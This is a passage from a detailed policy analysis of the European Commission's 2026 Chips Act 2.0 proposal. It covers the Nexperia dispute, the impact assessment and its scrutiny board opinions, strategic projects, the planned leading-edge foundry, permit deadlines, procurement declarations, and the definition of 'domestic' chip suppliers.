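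Carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. They could not immediately switch to another supplier's part because they have to test and approve even cheap parts before using them. The European Commission puts the lost output at EUR 5 billion, compared with over EUR 100 billion for European carmakers in the shortage of 2021 and 2022. Its source for the EUR 5 billion is a magazine article about carmakers preparing for the crisis, so the figure is a rough estimate at best.

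China eased the controls in early November, and shipments of available chips resumed. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, leaving the court's measures in force. Supplies remained uncertain, and in December Honda was still planning to halt plants in Japan and China for lack of chips.

A year later the two sides were suing each other in both countries. A Chinese court froze Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth around EUR 274 million, in a case in which Wingtech is seeking CNY 8 billion (about EUR 1 billion) in damages, according to Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia sued Wingtech, its own former chief executive Zhang Xuezheng and its Chinese arm, accusing them of building a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the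 claim and accuses the Dutch managers of discriminating against Chinese investors, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-linked newspaper.

The most recent major ruling, issued by the Enterprise Chamber on 11 November 2026, allows the officials to ask investors whether they would take a minority or majority stake in Nexperia, and forbids Wingtech to obstruct the officials. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports, from Wingtech's filing, that fines for breaking the order could reach EUR 300 million. Wingtech will appeal and maintains that the ruling has no effect in China. The officials argue that giving Wingtech back control would endanger Nexperia, because several major countries are introducing export controls and other policies that could hurt it.

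Wingtech says the officials have proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outside investors take control of the rest. The officials deny trying to divide Nexperia. But the two halves are already operating more independently. The Chinese arm began looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025 and has since rebuilt much of its supply chain, while the Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers.

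### Why cheap chips moved up the agenda

Nexperia's parts are much simpler than the AI processors that the members of Parliament had in mind. The company had a head office and fabs in Europe, but these did not protect its customers. The weak point was packaging, which official plans had tended to treat as less important than fabrication. The European Commission notes that China and Taiwan have 58% of the world's contract packaging and testing plants, and Southeast Asia another 12.5%. None of the 20 largest companies in the business has its head office in the EU.

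Europe's fabs for mature chips are also under pressure. China's share of global capital spending on chips rose from 6.8% in 2012 to 42.3% in 2024, then fell to 36.5% in 2025. The Commission fears that the new Asian plants will produce more mature chips than the market needs. The resulting low prices would help carmakers for a while, but if they drove European producers out of business, the next dispute could do more damage than the one over Nexperia.

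The dispute most clearly affected the first-of-a-kind rule. Under the 2023 Chips Act, a plant qualified by being innovative, which was an obstacle for a company that wanted to package ordinary car chips in Europe. In the impact assessment for the new law, the Commission writes that plants for mainstream chips or packaging could qualify if they relieve a chokepoint and make the EU more resilient, citing Nexperia as the reason. Several similar projects could qualify at the same time, provided that they do not create overcapacity or crowd out private investment. The Commission says this only clarifies what its practice already allowed, but it also reports that some governments hesitated to back such projects, so they had evidently read the rule differently. It cites Nexperia again in support of a supply declaration in public tenders, and the dispute also strengthened the case for new crisis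 tools.

A packaging plant in Europe would have reduced the effect of the Chinese export block, but it would not have settled who controls Nexperia. A foreign-owned company could end up in the same kind of dispute even if all its production were in the EU. Even after the Nexperia dispute, the Commission's proposal gives "the highest priority" to a project for a leading-edge fab with advanced packaging, so mature chips were added to plans that were already expensive.

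### Three options for a new chip law

In the impact assessment, the step it had skipped in 2022, the Commission compared three ways of solving the problem:

| Option | Measures | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The 2023 Chips Act continues as it is | Some growth where Europe is already strong, but gaps in advanced chips and packaging remain |
| Better conditions | More research support, a clearer first-of-a-kind rule, faster permits, a label for chip regions, a data platform for companies, information requests before a crisis, training | More planned projects go ahead, mostly for mature chips |
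| "Strategic sovereignty" | All of the above, plus strategic projects with EU funding, public purchasing of new European chips, and a supply declaration in tenders | New capacity in both mature and advanced chips |

The second option needs hardly any public money, and part of its benefit is easy to calculate. Design and permits for a new fab take 16 to 18 months in the EU, about 7.5 months longer than in Taiwan. If each year of delay adds 5% to a project's cost, the extra wait adds about 3%, or EUR 625 million for a EUR 20 billion fab. Few European projects are anywhere near that size, and a new law would save the full amount only if it closed the whole gap with Taiwan.

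The European Commission preferred the third option because it thought better conditions would not be enough. By its own figures, production costs are around 16% lower in the United States than in the EU, and up to 50% lower in the leading Asian locations. The 3% is a share of investment, so it is not directly comparable with these figures, but faster permits clearly can't make up a difference that large. The second option also does nothing about demand, so companies would keep investing in mature chips, for which Europe already has customers. The Commission rated the two options about equally efficient, since the third would cost more but have a greater expected effect, and chose the third for that effect.

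This is a plausible argument for doing more than the second option, but a weaker one for the exact package the Commission chose. The third option includes everything in the second, so it was almost bound to look more effective. The Commission never compared it with, for example, a programme limited to packaging and mature chips, or one that funded factories without trying to create demand. The choice also depends on funding that nobody has yet approved. The Commission writes that the EU's chip budget would have to grow at least tenfold, and that the benefits would be smaller if it did not.

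The Commission rejected two stricter ideas early on. One would have obliged operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to use "trusted chips". The other would have allowed the Commission to demand detailed data, including business secrets, from any chip company at any time. Both overlapped with other laws, particularly on cybersecurity, and the Commission also worried about the competitiveness of European industries that use chips.

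### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's objections

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the Commission, checks the quality of impact assessments. A department that receives a negative opinion must revise its report and resubmit it. The Board's *Impact assessment / European Chips Act 2.0* (2026) contains its two opinions on the chip law. The first, which followed a hearing on 28 January 2026, was negative.

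The Board found that the department had not properly established what the EU could already make and what it needed, for either mature or leading-edge chips. The department had not defined how much sovereignty it wanted for each type. It had also not shown how the measures would work together, or made clear what they would cost in total and who would pay. The Board also questioned the plan to stimulate demand, since demand for many kinds of chips was already strong in the EU and worldwide. It told the department to justify this part better or leave it out.

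The Commission kept it, arguing that Europe's demand for advanced chips does little for a local fab because many of those chips arrive inside imported equipment. That is a good answer to the Board's question, but it also means public buyers would have to make up for a very large shortage of private customers.

The department resubmitted the report on 11 March. On 30 March the Board gave a positive opinion with reservations, noting that the analysis of the value chain and Europe's position in it had improved. The Commission could go ahead once it had dealt with three remaining problems.

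The Board still could not tell what the measure on "trusted chips" would involve. The measure was a milder version of the idea the Commission had rejected, and was meant to encourage public buyers to choose such chips. The Board wanted the report to make clear that it created incentives and no obligations. The Commission renamed the measure and rewrote it as a recommendation. Public buyers in critical sectors could ask bidders to declare where their chips come from, and consider the answers alongside price. The Commission still wants a larger share of chips to come from EU companies and from countries it considers equally reliable, and its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) still calls the measure "the incentivising of domestic chips or equivalent".

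The second reservation concerned how the supply and demand measures would support each other. In response, the European Commission describes how they could work for a European AI chip. EU research money would pay for the early work, a strategic project would bring the chip into production, and publicly supported AI computing centres would be among the first buyers. If five planned AI Gigafactories of 100 megawatts each set aside 5% of their capacity for European technology, they would reserve 25 megawatts in total.

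This explains the order of the steps, but 25 megawatts of chips would do almost nothing to fill a fab. At the Commission's assumption of one kilowatt per chip, 25 megawatts is 25,000 chips. A wafer holds roughly 60 large AI chips, so they would need a little over 400 wafers. That is less than a day's output at Intel's plant in Ireland, where the Commission estimates leading-edge capacity at 35,000 wafers a month. The Commission presents the 25 megawatts as a trial that would give European designers a reputation, and it may be enough for that purpose.

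The European Commission's answer to the third reservation, on the risk of wasting money, was the least convincing. The Board had asked for a better analysis of how public and private capital might go to the wrong places, and of whether the supported plants could compete in the long run given Europe's higher costs. The Commission replied that the revised report assesses the cost of each measure, but a cost estimate alone does not show whether a measure is a good investment. The published report's table of contents lists a section called "Risks and unintended consequences", but the report does not contain it. The report does mention a few risks elsewhere, for instance that a wider first-of-a-kind rule could spread national subsidies too thinly.

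European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), published in November, found that the proposal matched the preferred option, but that the Commission had only briefly assessed how it fit with other EU policies.

### Postponements and leaks

The CADA had even more difficulty passing review. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains two negative opinions, followed by a positive one dated 8 May. After the first hearing, on 14 January, the Board called the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible". A second negative opinion is normally final, and a department then needs political guidance on whether to continue. The draft CADA would also have public bodies compare open source software with closed products when they buy, and the Board asked who would decide whether an open source program was as good as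 its rival and whether public bodies had the expertise to judge.

The Commission postponed the package several times, as Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) noted on the day of publication. One of the planned dates was 27 May, a week before the Commission presented it. The CADA was probably the main cause of the later delays. The chip proposal had the Board's approval by the end of March, but the department responsible for the CADA did not submit its third version until 30 April. The chip proposal had to wait because the Commission was presenting the four initiatives together.

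Drafts leaked shortly before publication. The version described in Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks to harness open source in its tech sovereignty strategy* already contained the main points of the final chip proposal, including a leading-edge fab with pilot production between 2030 and 2033, the label for chip regions and a crisis plan by mid-2027. It also already included a supply criterion for public buyers to use. For open source, the draft promised business accelerators and help finding early customers among public bodies. The documented changes to the chip measures therefore came earlier, between the Board's two opinions and in the revision after the second.

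## June 2026: the proposals to build chip design and manufacturing capacity

The 2023 Chips Act left a gap between its pilot lines and the factories it helped to subsidise. Two chapters of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) address this gap. Chapter II would continue the research pillar as the Chips for Europe Initiative 2.0. Chapter III would let the Commission select industrial projects for faster permits and public support. Parliament and the Council can still amend any article.

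### The six components of the Chips for Europe Initiative 2.0

Article 4 lists six components. Under Article 12, the Chips Joint Undertaking would run five of them: design, pilot lines, quantum chips, competence centres and photonics. The Joint Undertaking is a partnership in which the EU, national governments and industry jointly finance chip research. The sixth component, the Chips Fund, would stay with the EU's investment programmes.

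The main instrument for design is still the shared online platform. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026), the platform had a coordination team, support engineers and a cloud contractor by May 2026, but negotiations with the main vendors of design software were continuing. The Commission hoped to finish them by autumn and open the first full-scale facilities by the end of the year. It also wants to add process design kits, the files that describe what a particular production line can make. A start-up could then design a chip from the start for one of the pilot lines, or for a commercial fab that agrees to share its kit. The platform makes the big vendors' tools affordable for small companies, so it will not reduce Europe's dependence on those vendors. Open source design tools, which the Commission also wants to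 support, might do so in the long run.

The five pilot lines would continue, with more emphasis on industrial use. "Lab to Fab Accelerators", focused on advanced packaging, are meant to get the results into companies quickly. The Commission may also support new pilot lines, for instance for transistors stacked on top of one another. It could also support "pilot testbeds", where companies combine several new components in a nearly finished product, and it gives smart glasses as an example.

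Quantum chips are much further from the market. Each of the six quantum pilot lines covers a different way of building them: superconducting circuits, spins, photons, diamond, neutral atoms and trapped ions. The Commission plans to vary its support as the technologies mature, which is sensible while nobody knows which will succeed. It would also keep the national competence centres and consider opening new ones or changing the focus of existing ones.

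Photonics is the new component. A photonic integrated circuit guides light through channels on a chip, much as an ordinary chip guides current through wires. Light can carry more data over a distance than current can, with less energy. This is valuable in AI data centres, where thousands of accelerators constantly exchange data. The Commission therefore plans demonstrators that put optical connections in the same package as the electronics. It also plans demonstrators for laser distance sensors and displays.

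The component is only partly new, because the PIXEurope pilot line was already running under the 2023 Chips Act. PIXEurope offers fabrication at 14 sites, in materials that include silicon and indium phosphide, which generates light far better than silicon. Article 5 would add design libraries, design software and open-access plants for prototypes and production. The plants would be the most useful addition, because a photonics start-up needs somewhere to order more than a few samples.

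The Chips Fund would focus more on companies past the start-up stage, where the evaluation had found private capital especially scarce. The Commission expects the Scaleup Europe Fund, a separate fund for growing technology companies, to provide considerable sums.

Article 7 adds "grand challenges", large programmes that each pursue one technical or commercial goal. None had started by May 2026. The Commission's suggestions include cutting computing's energy use by a factor of about 1,000 and developing European processors for cloud and AI services. It also suggests that 100 fabless start-ups should have sent a chip design to a fab by 2035, with ten of them valued at over a billion dollars. That would be a very ambitious goal for a region that earns about 1% of the world's fabless revenue, but anyone could check whether Europe had met it.

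The Initiative 2.0 mostly continues existing work, which suits pilot lines that have only just opened. Its weak point is that Article 3 provides support only under the EU budget that ends in 2027. Even if Parliament and the Council agreed quickly, it would depend on the next budget almost immediately.

### How a project gets special status

The Chips Act 2.0 would create two statuses for industrial projects. "European semiconductor technology initiative" would replace the 2023 labels "integrated production facility" and "open EU foundry", while "strategic project" would be new.

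| | European semiconductor technology initiative | Strategic project |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | A company or consortium applies to the Commission | Companies answer a call from the Chips Joint Undertaking |
| First-of-a-kind | Required | Optional, but the Commission records whether the project qualifies |
| More than one member state | Benefits must reach beyond the host country | Cooperation or public support must involve several countries |
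| Public money | National | National and EU |
| Decision | Commission, within three months of a complete application | Commission, after the Joint Undertaking's evaluation |

A company can apply for technology initiative status for a new plant or a major upgrade of an existing one. It must submit a business plan covering the project's whole life, show that it has run similar projects before, prove that the host government is ready to support it, and explain how it protects trade secrets. In return, the company commits to continued innovation in the EU and to training workers. The Commission consults the European Semiconductor Board, which is made up of member state representatives, before deciding.

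Article 14(5) clarifies that a company can obtain the status without a subsidy. This would remove a misunderstanding, but it would not by itself have helped the unsubsidised company that applied in 2024, because its project failed the first-of-a-kind test.

The Commission would choose priority areas for strategic projects after consulting the Board, and the Chips Joint Undertaking would publish calls and evaluate the proposals. The Commission would then grant strategic project status to the winning proposals that meet the legal criteria, if the applicants want it. A proposal that passes the evaluation but receives no EU money could also become a strategic project, if the applicants agree. The status would still bring faster permits and might persuade a national government or a bank to fund it.

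Projects with either status count as being in the public interest. They can present their technology to potential buyers in a "demand forum" and get the Board's advice on financing. Technology initiatives also get preferential access to the pilot lines, and their production plants must join a platform for sharing supply chain data. If they make chips for other companies, they must keep their customers' designs confidential. Strategic projects have the same rights and duties if they meet the same requirements. Both types of project would have to accept priority-rated orders in a crisis.

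### Who counts as "domestic"

Only "domestic undertakings" can carry out either kind of project, but the term covers many companies from outside Europe. Under Article 2(31), it includes companies owned and controlled from any country that has a free trade agreement, a customs union or a chip partnership with the EU, or that has signed the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are parties to that agreement, but China is not. Intel, Samsung and TSMC would count as domestic, but Nexperia presumably would not as long as China's Wingtech owns it.

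Both kinds of project must also show that they will make their supply chains less dependent on non-domestic companies. Under the definition of "domestic", this mostly means buying less from Chinese suppliers. The rule fits the Commission's aim of diversification well but does much less for control, because an American owner could close a "domestic" plant in Europe as freely as any other. Article 16(3) is somewhat stricter for strategic projects, whose participants must normally be legal entities in the EU, but a European subsidiary of a foreign company would meet that condition.

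The Commission could withdraw either status if the application contained incorrect information or the project no longer met the requirements. It would first have to hear the operator and consult the Board, and the operator could appeal. An operator could ask for changes to its plans if circumstances changed unexpectedly. A technology initiative that lost its status would lose the benefits but would still have to accept priority-rated orders in a crisis until the end of the period originally set.

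The draft has a gap on ownership, which matters after the Nexperia dispute. Article 15 allows a technology initiative to lose its status if it breaches the requirements in Article 14(6), but the domestic ownership requirement is in Article 14(1). Read literally, the draft would let a plant obtain the status and keep it after a sale to a Chinese company. The Commission can withdraw a strategic project's status over any of the criteria, including ownership. However, the clause that should keep former strategic projects subject to priority-rated orders cites Article 43(1), on joint purchasing, instead of Article 42(1). Parliament and the Council could fix both problems by changing a few words.

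### A wider first-of-a-kind rule

First-of-a-kind status also helps a government justify a subsidy, so it matters even to companies that want no other special status. European Parliament Research says the 2023 Chips Act focused too much on very large factories and too little on design, packaging, materials and demand. Article 2(10) of the proposal would address the gaps in design, packaging and materials.

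The 2023 definition already covered chip plants, including packaging plants, and manufacturing equipment and its key components. The new one adds materials and other inputs used mainly in chipmaking. It also adds electronics manufacturing, including printed circuit boards, the base layers for advanced packages, and the assembly of chips into systems. Design would qualify only in its last stages, when engineers adapt a circuit to a particular manufacturing process and send it to a fab for a prototype. A company developing a new processor architecture would still fall under the ordinary rules on research subsidies.

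A change of one word may have the greatest effect. Under the 2023 Chips Act, an innovation qualified if it was not yet "substantively" present in the EU or planned there. Under the proposal, it would qualify if it was not yet "sufficiently" present to ensure the EU's resilience and security of supply. A technology made at only one European plant might therefore fail the old test but pass the new one, because one plant may not be able to replace lost imports.

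A company that wants to package ordinary car chips in Europe would still have to offer some innovation, but automating the packaging process can count as innovation. If another company is already planning a similar plant, the second company can argue that the two plants together would reduce an excessive dependence on China. The Commission would examine how concentrated the existing supply is, as well as the risk of overcapacity.

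A recognised project would still need State aid approval, the Commission's separate decision on whether a national subsidy distorts competition too much. A project could pass the first-of-a-kind test and still receive less money than requested. The Commission intends to run the two procedures in parallel to save time, but the three-month deadline applies only to recognition. The proposal sets no deadline for subsidy approval, which companies had already criticised as slow.

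### Six priority areas for strategic projects

In an annex, the Commission describes the strategic projects it has in mind:

| Area | What the project would deliver |
|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | An open foundry for leading-edge chips, with advanced packaging |
| AI chips and systems | Prototypes of AI accelerators and complete server racks, tested on a common EU testbed |
| Car processors | A RISC-V processor for autonomous driving that carmakers can use |
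| Memory | A European memory fab, possibly starting with a pilot line |
| Leading-edge design | Chip designs for AI, supercomputers, telecoms, defence and industry |
| Key segments of the value chain | Plants that remove a particular weakness, such as packaging for mainstream chips |

The AI, car and design projects overlap considerably. They would also need a foreign foundry at first, since the Commission does not plan to produce leading-edge chips in the EU before 2030. They could still bring Europe more value than a fab would for the same money, because designers keep a large share of a chip's profits.

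Demand is most obvious for memory. In 2026 manufacturers shifted production to the fast memory that AI accelerators use, and European companies struggled to obtain standard memory. But the market may have changed by the time a new fab opens. Qimonda, a German memory maker with a large plant in Dresden, filed for insolvency in 2009 after prices collapsed. The Commission suggests choosing a specialised product, such as low-power memory, and building a pilot line before full production, which would limit this risk.

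### The open foundry

The proposal gives more weight to demand, design and mature chips, as did the draft described before publication in Bits&Chips' *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority*. However, Article 19 reserves "the highest priority" for a foundry for advanced chips. The foundry would be open to different customers and could occupy one site or several. It would also do its own advanced packaging, placing chips side by side (2.5D) and stacking them (3D). The Commission says pilot production "could be envisaged" between 2030 and 2033.

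Neither Article 19 nor the annex specifies a node. Elsewhere in the proposal, the Commission uses "leading-edge" for chips below 5 nanometres. In TSMC's numbering this means 3 nanometres and below, because its 4-nanometre process is a variant of the 5-nanometre one. The choice of node matters a great deal. TSMC began mass production at 3 nanometres at the end of 2022, so a European plant that started with that technology in 2033 would be more than ten years behind TSMC.

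The foundry would provide some insurance against a war over Taiwan or foreign export controls cutting off the supply of advanced processors. The EU could not simply order its existing plants to make them, because the only one with the technology, Intel's in Ireland, makes Intel's own chips. ASML gives Europe bargaining power before a crisis, but that can't replace missing processors once one has started. An open foundry could also produce small batches with a traceable supply chain for defence or medical companies, whereas the largest foundries have more reason to serve customers who order millions of chips.

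A European fab would also benefit European research. Without one, companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States will probably be the first to profit from the processes that the NanoIC pilot line develops.

The Commission estimates the cost at EUR 20 to 40 billion of public and private money, compared with about EUR 32 billion for all eleven facilities approved under the 2023 Chips Act. The spending would also have to continue. TSMC spent about USD 41 billion on plant and equipment in 2025, and a foundry that can't afford the next process node will lose the customers who want it. GlobalFoundries gave up its 7-nanometre process in 2018 for financial reasons.

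It is also unclear who would buy the chips. The French official Amandine Reix said France was "quite happy" with the Chips Act 2.0 as a whole but wanted to see that there was "really demand in Europe" for the foundry, according to Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes*.

A rough calculation supports her doubts. EU plants build around 12 million cars a year. If each had a leading-edge processor of 200 square millimetres, about 300 of which fit on a wafer, carmakers would need 40,000 wafers a year. Intel's plant in Ireland can process almost that many in a month. The foundry could be smaller, but each wafer would then cost more. The foundry would therefore need customers outside Europe, or European data centres would have to buy European AI chips, which hardly exist yet. The trial purchases planned for the AI Gigafactories would be far too small to fill it.

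Manufacturers also need to know how to keep faulty chips to a minimum, which engineers learn mainly by running wafers for years. Japan is testing whether a newcomer can catch up. Rapidus, founded in 2022, licensed 2-nanometre technology from IBM and also works with imec, the Belgian institute that coordinates NanoIC. It started a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and presented working transistors that July. This progress suggests that a European consortium with a good partner could reach the same stage.

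Rapidus is a less encouraging precedent for financing. By spring 2025 the Japanese government had committed about JPY 1.7 trillion (roughly EUR 10 billion), whereas the eight founding shareholders had started the company with JPY 7.3 billion (about EUR 50 million). Rapidus estimated that it would need around JPY 5 trillion in total (about EUR 30 billion), which is the middle of the Commission's range. It aimed to start mass production in 2027. Working transistors from a pilot line don't show whether a newcomer will attract enough customers, so Rapidus supports the technical case for the European foundry much more than the commercial one.

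The alternative is to bring in a company that already makes such chips. The Commission wants "credible technology and manufacturing partners", including international ones, but names none. TSMC, Intel and Samsung would all qualify as domestic, so the law would hardly stand in their way. They may still have little reason to come:

- TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, where it has American customers such as Apple and Nvidia. In Dresden it chose older nodes that suit European buyers. Taiwan also requires TSMC's plants abroad to stay behind its newest technology at home, though this need not rule out 3 nanometres by the 2030s.
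- Intel has already given up Magdeburg, where it had subsidies on offer but no committed customers.
- Samsung slowed down its fab in Taylor, Texas, for lack of customers. The plant's prospects improved in July 2025, when Tesla placed an order worth USD 16.5 billion.

All three companies seem to build where their customers are, and subsidies alone have not been enough. If one of them built the foundry, Europe would gain production and skills, but a foreign company would probably control the technology. A European-led consortium would have more control but take a much greater technical risk. The Commission has not said which it prefers.

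Demand looks like the more serious obstacle, and the proposal does little to address it before construction begins. Article 19(3) requires only that the foundry take the wishes of potential buyers into account. A duty to secure binding orders before construction would be a better safeguard against another failure like Magdeburg. Since the foundry may have several sites, the consortium could also start with advanced packaging, which would be useful for chips from other fabs even if the leading-edge fab never opened. Article 19 requires the Commission to prioritise the project but does not require anyone to build it. The first step would be an informal call for companies to express interest.

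### Permits within 12 months

Under Article 21, authorities would have at most 12 months to decide on all the permits for a technology initiative or strategic project. These include building, chemical and grid connection permits as well as environmental assessments. The company would submit a single application to a "one-stop shop", which would have 45 days to confirm that it was complete or ask for missing documents. Within 30 days of receiving them, it could make one more request, but not about new subjects. The 12 months would start only when the application was complete, so a company that applied with documents missing could wait much longer.

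Chip projects would receive any special status that national law gives to projects of the highest national importance. Authorities could not normally require a company to repeat a study. The projects would also qualify for the faster procedures in a separate proposal on environmental assessments, which is not yet law either.

The Commission justifies the time limit by the cost of delay. In its impact assessment, it uses a delay of 7.5 extra months at 5% of a project's cost per year, which adds 3.125% to the total. On the Commission's EUR 20 billion fab, that is EUR 625 million, or about EUR 83 million a month. For Infineon's EUR 3.54 billion plant in Dresden, it would be about EUR 111 million.

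The law would probably save less than this. The 7.5 months cover design as well as permits, but the time limit covers only permits. The limit also makes no difference where authorities already decide within a year. In Dresden, the partners in ESMC announced their plant in August 2023 and broke ground in August 2024. Countries with slower authorities should gain more if those authorities meet the limit, but the Chips Act 2.0 itself has no penalty for missing it.

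### A label for chip regions

Articles 26 to 29 would create a "European Semiconductor Region of Excellence" label. A regional authority would apply with the support of its national government, and the Commission would decide within three months. The application would have to include an investment plan with a ten-year vision. The region would have to describe how it will provide clean energy, water, land and transport links, speed up permits, train workers and attract private investment. It would then report on its progress every year.

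The plan may be more useful than the label, since regional and national authorities would have to agree on power lines and water supplies before a company asks for them. A label can't quickly create the suppliers, universities and skilled workers that drew ESMC to Dresden. Labelled regions would also join a network to exchange experience and present themselves to investors.

The label comes with no money of its own, like the design centre label that the Commission never introduced. It is only slightly better in this respect, because EU programmes "may" take it into account when they select projects. Its main value would be as a signal to foreign investors. But the proposal doesn't limit how many regions can receive the label, and it has no procedure for withdrawing it from one that fails to carry out its plan. If nearly every region with a chip company obtained the label, it would not help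 an investor choose between Dresden, Grenoble and Catania.

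## June 2026: chip demand, public purchasing and supply crises

A new chip fab needs customers as well as land, power and skilled workers. European industries buy many kinds of chips in small volumes, and public bodies rarely coordinate their purchases. The European Commission wants to pool these orders to make up for the 2023 Chips Act's neglect of demand.

Europe already has plenty of demand for chips, but in 2026 buyers mostly wanted memory and AI accelerators from Asian and American companies. The demand measures therefore have to win over customers who already have a supplier. Yet in the annexes to the proposal, the European Commission plans to measure progress on demand by how much key sectors, such as cars, energy and data centres, spend on chips, wherever the chips come from. By that measure, the third quarter of 2026 would count as great progress, because Europe's spending on chips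 more than doubled.

### Four measures to bring in customers

The Commission wants some of the grand challenges to create markets as well as technology. Besides the targets for energy use and start-ups, it suggests programmes for smart glasses, shared hardware platforms in cars and "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that AI controls. Physical AI probably suits Europe best, because robots need the power chips, microcontrollers and sensors that European companies already make, and Europe has robot makers and carmakers to buy them. But the programmes would end before regular sales begin, so companies would have to find their first commercial customers themselves.

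At the demand forum, companies with technology initiatives, strategic projects or one of the 2023 labels could present what they make, and potential buyers could describe what their industry needs. The demand accelerators would go further, with common technical roadmaps, pilot projects and chips that makers and users design together. An Industrial Alliance for Semiconductors would run both and replace an existing industry alliance. The Commission would chair the new alliance and appoint its members.

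Carmakers that agree on a common specification could spread the cost of developing a processor over far more cars, because development costs about the same whether one carmaker uses the chip or three. Competition law allows competitors to discuss what a chip should do, but not the prices or volumes they are planning, and an investor in a new fab most wants to know the volumes. Neither the forum nor the accelerators would oblige anyone to buy.

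Innovation procurement is the only one of the four measures that brings in a paying buyer. The Chips Joint Undertaking would help public bodies in different countries jointly buy systems containing new chips, and then deploy those systems. The Commission would add guidance on two existing procedures. In pre-commercial procurement, a public body pays several companies to develop competing prototypes, without promising to buy the result. In an innovation partnership, it can pay for the development and then buy the product.

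The European Commission presents innovation procurement mainly as help for start-ups and growing companies. That aim is realistic, because a hospital or computing centre that uses a new chip successfully gives the chip's designer a reference to show other customers. But Article 10 of the proposal sets no budget or purchasing target, so it can't replace the large private orders that a foundry needs.

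### What a public buyer could ask

Under Article 30, a publicly owned grid operator buying control equipment for its substations, for example, could ask each bidder for a security of supply declaration about the chips in the equipment. The article allows this but "does not yet require" it, according to Mondaq. The rule would apply to tenders from one year after the law takes effect, in the sectors that EU cybersecurity law lists as critical, including energy, transport, health, public administration, waste management and parts of manufacturing.

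The declaration would contain:

- the companies that supply the chips, and the proportion of them that are "domestic"
- the bid's contribution to the European supply chain, for instance through chips from a first-of-a-kind plant or a strategic project
- the bidder's plan for disruptions, such as a second supplier, if feasible a domestic one
- any Commission recommendation or obligation that applies to this equipment
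- a risk assessment, where the Commission has classed the sector as prone to chip supply problems

The operator could then set requirements based on these points, as a technical specification, a condition for taking part, an award criterion or a contract clause. It would have to announce them in advance, and they would have to be "ancillary and non-decisive in the award of the contract".

That phrase will be hard to apply. In a close contest, a criterion worth five points out of 100 can decide the winner, and a criterion that can never do so is pointless. The phrase fits a technical specification even less well, because a bid that fails to meet one is normally excluded. The Commission presumably has a small weighting in mind, but a losing bidder could challenge the wording in court. Article 30 offers much less than the "preferential access" to public contracts that Agence Europe reported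 the law would create for chips made in Europe.

The declarations might be more useful as a source of information. They would show public buyers which companies' chips are in critical equipment, provided that the bidders know. A maker of substation controls often buys finished circuit boards from a supplier that may have bought the chips from a distributor. Buyers would have to give the names of domestic suppliers to a national authority, which would check them and compile a list. They would not have to pass on the names of the other suppliers, so the list would omit the ones that worry the authorities more.

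### How the rule could become compulsory

Under Article 31, the Commission could tighten the rule in two steps. If its monitoring revealed a possible supply risk, it could make recommendations to public buyers on using domestic chip suppliers. If the risk persisted, it could name the equipment for which buyers must request a declaration, though they could still choose a bid with no domestic chips. The Commission would have to consult the European Semiconductor Board each time, but Article 31 does not provide for a vote by the member states.

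Only the compulsory version needs exceptions, because a buyer can leave out a voluntary declaration. A buyer could set the obligation aside if only one supplier can deliver and there is no reasonable alternative, or if it has received no suitable bids, including in a similar tender in the previous two years. It could also do so if the costs would be disproportionate or the equipment technically incompatible.

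The cost exception is narrower than it looks because chips are often a small part of a product's price. A buyer may presume that costs are disproportionate if the difference exceeds 25% of the value of the tender. If a hospital scanner costs EUR 1 million and contains chips worth EUR 50,000, tripling the price of the chips makes the scanner only 10% more expensive, so the hospital would have to prove that the extra cost was disproportionate. The clause also refers to a point in Article 31 that doesn't exist, apparently a mistake for one in Article 30.

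Article 32 is much broader because it also covers private companies. The Commission could class a sector as "risk-prone" and advise its companies on second suppliers and risk assessments. The preamble mentions car making, data centres and industrial automation as candidates. If the sector did not do enough, the Commission could order specific measures, including stockpiling, use of a second supplier or rules on how companies buy chips.

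This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's assurance to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board that its measure on "trusted chips" was only a recommendation. Articles 31 and 32 would let the Commission turn recommendations into obligations later, again after only consulting the European Semiconductor Board. However, the draft sets no fine for a company that ignores an order to build up stocks or find a second supplier.

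### The ownership test, company by company

Whether a supplier is "domestic" depends on who owns and controls it, not on where its fabs are. Ownership means holding at least 50% of the company or a majority interest in it. Control means decisive influence over its strategy, for instance through the right to appoint most of the board.

A chip company passes the test if a company established in the EU owns and controls it, even if the chip company's own seat is elsewhere. Owners from the EU's trade and chip partners also qualify, as they do for technology initiatives and strategic projects. A chip partnership counts even if it is non-binding. Owners from the parties to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which open many of their public contracts to each other's companies, qualify too.

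| Supplier | Owner | Domestic under Article 2(31)? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's fab in Ireland | Intel, United States | Yes, through the procurement agreement |
| ESMC in Dresden | TSMC of Taiwan, with 70% | Yes, through the procurement agreement |
| Nexperia, Netherlands | Wingtech, China | No, if the ultimate owner counts |
| Infineon, Germany | Many shareholders, none with a majority | Clearly intended, but the wording does not fit |

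Infineon, the most obviously European company in the table, causes the greatest difficulty. The article requires that an EU company own and control any company with its seat in the EU, and Infineon has no such owner. Intel and TSMC themselves, as opposed to their subsidiaries, have the same problem. The sensible solution is to treat a company that nobody else controls according to where it is established, but the article does not say so.

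The wording leaves a loophole for Nexperia. A "Union undertaking" is any company established under the law of a member state, whoever owns it. A Chinese group that held a European chipmaker through a Dutch holding company could therefore argue that an EU company owns the chipmaker. A Hong Kong holding company might also work, because Hong Kong is a party to the procurement agreement in its own right. The preamble supports the stricter reading because it counts indirect control, and a court would probably adopt that reading. Adding "ultimately" to the article would settle the question.

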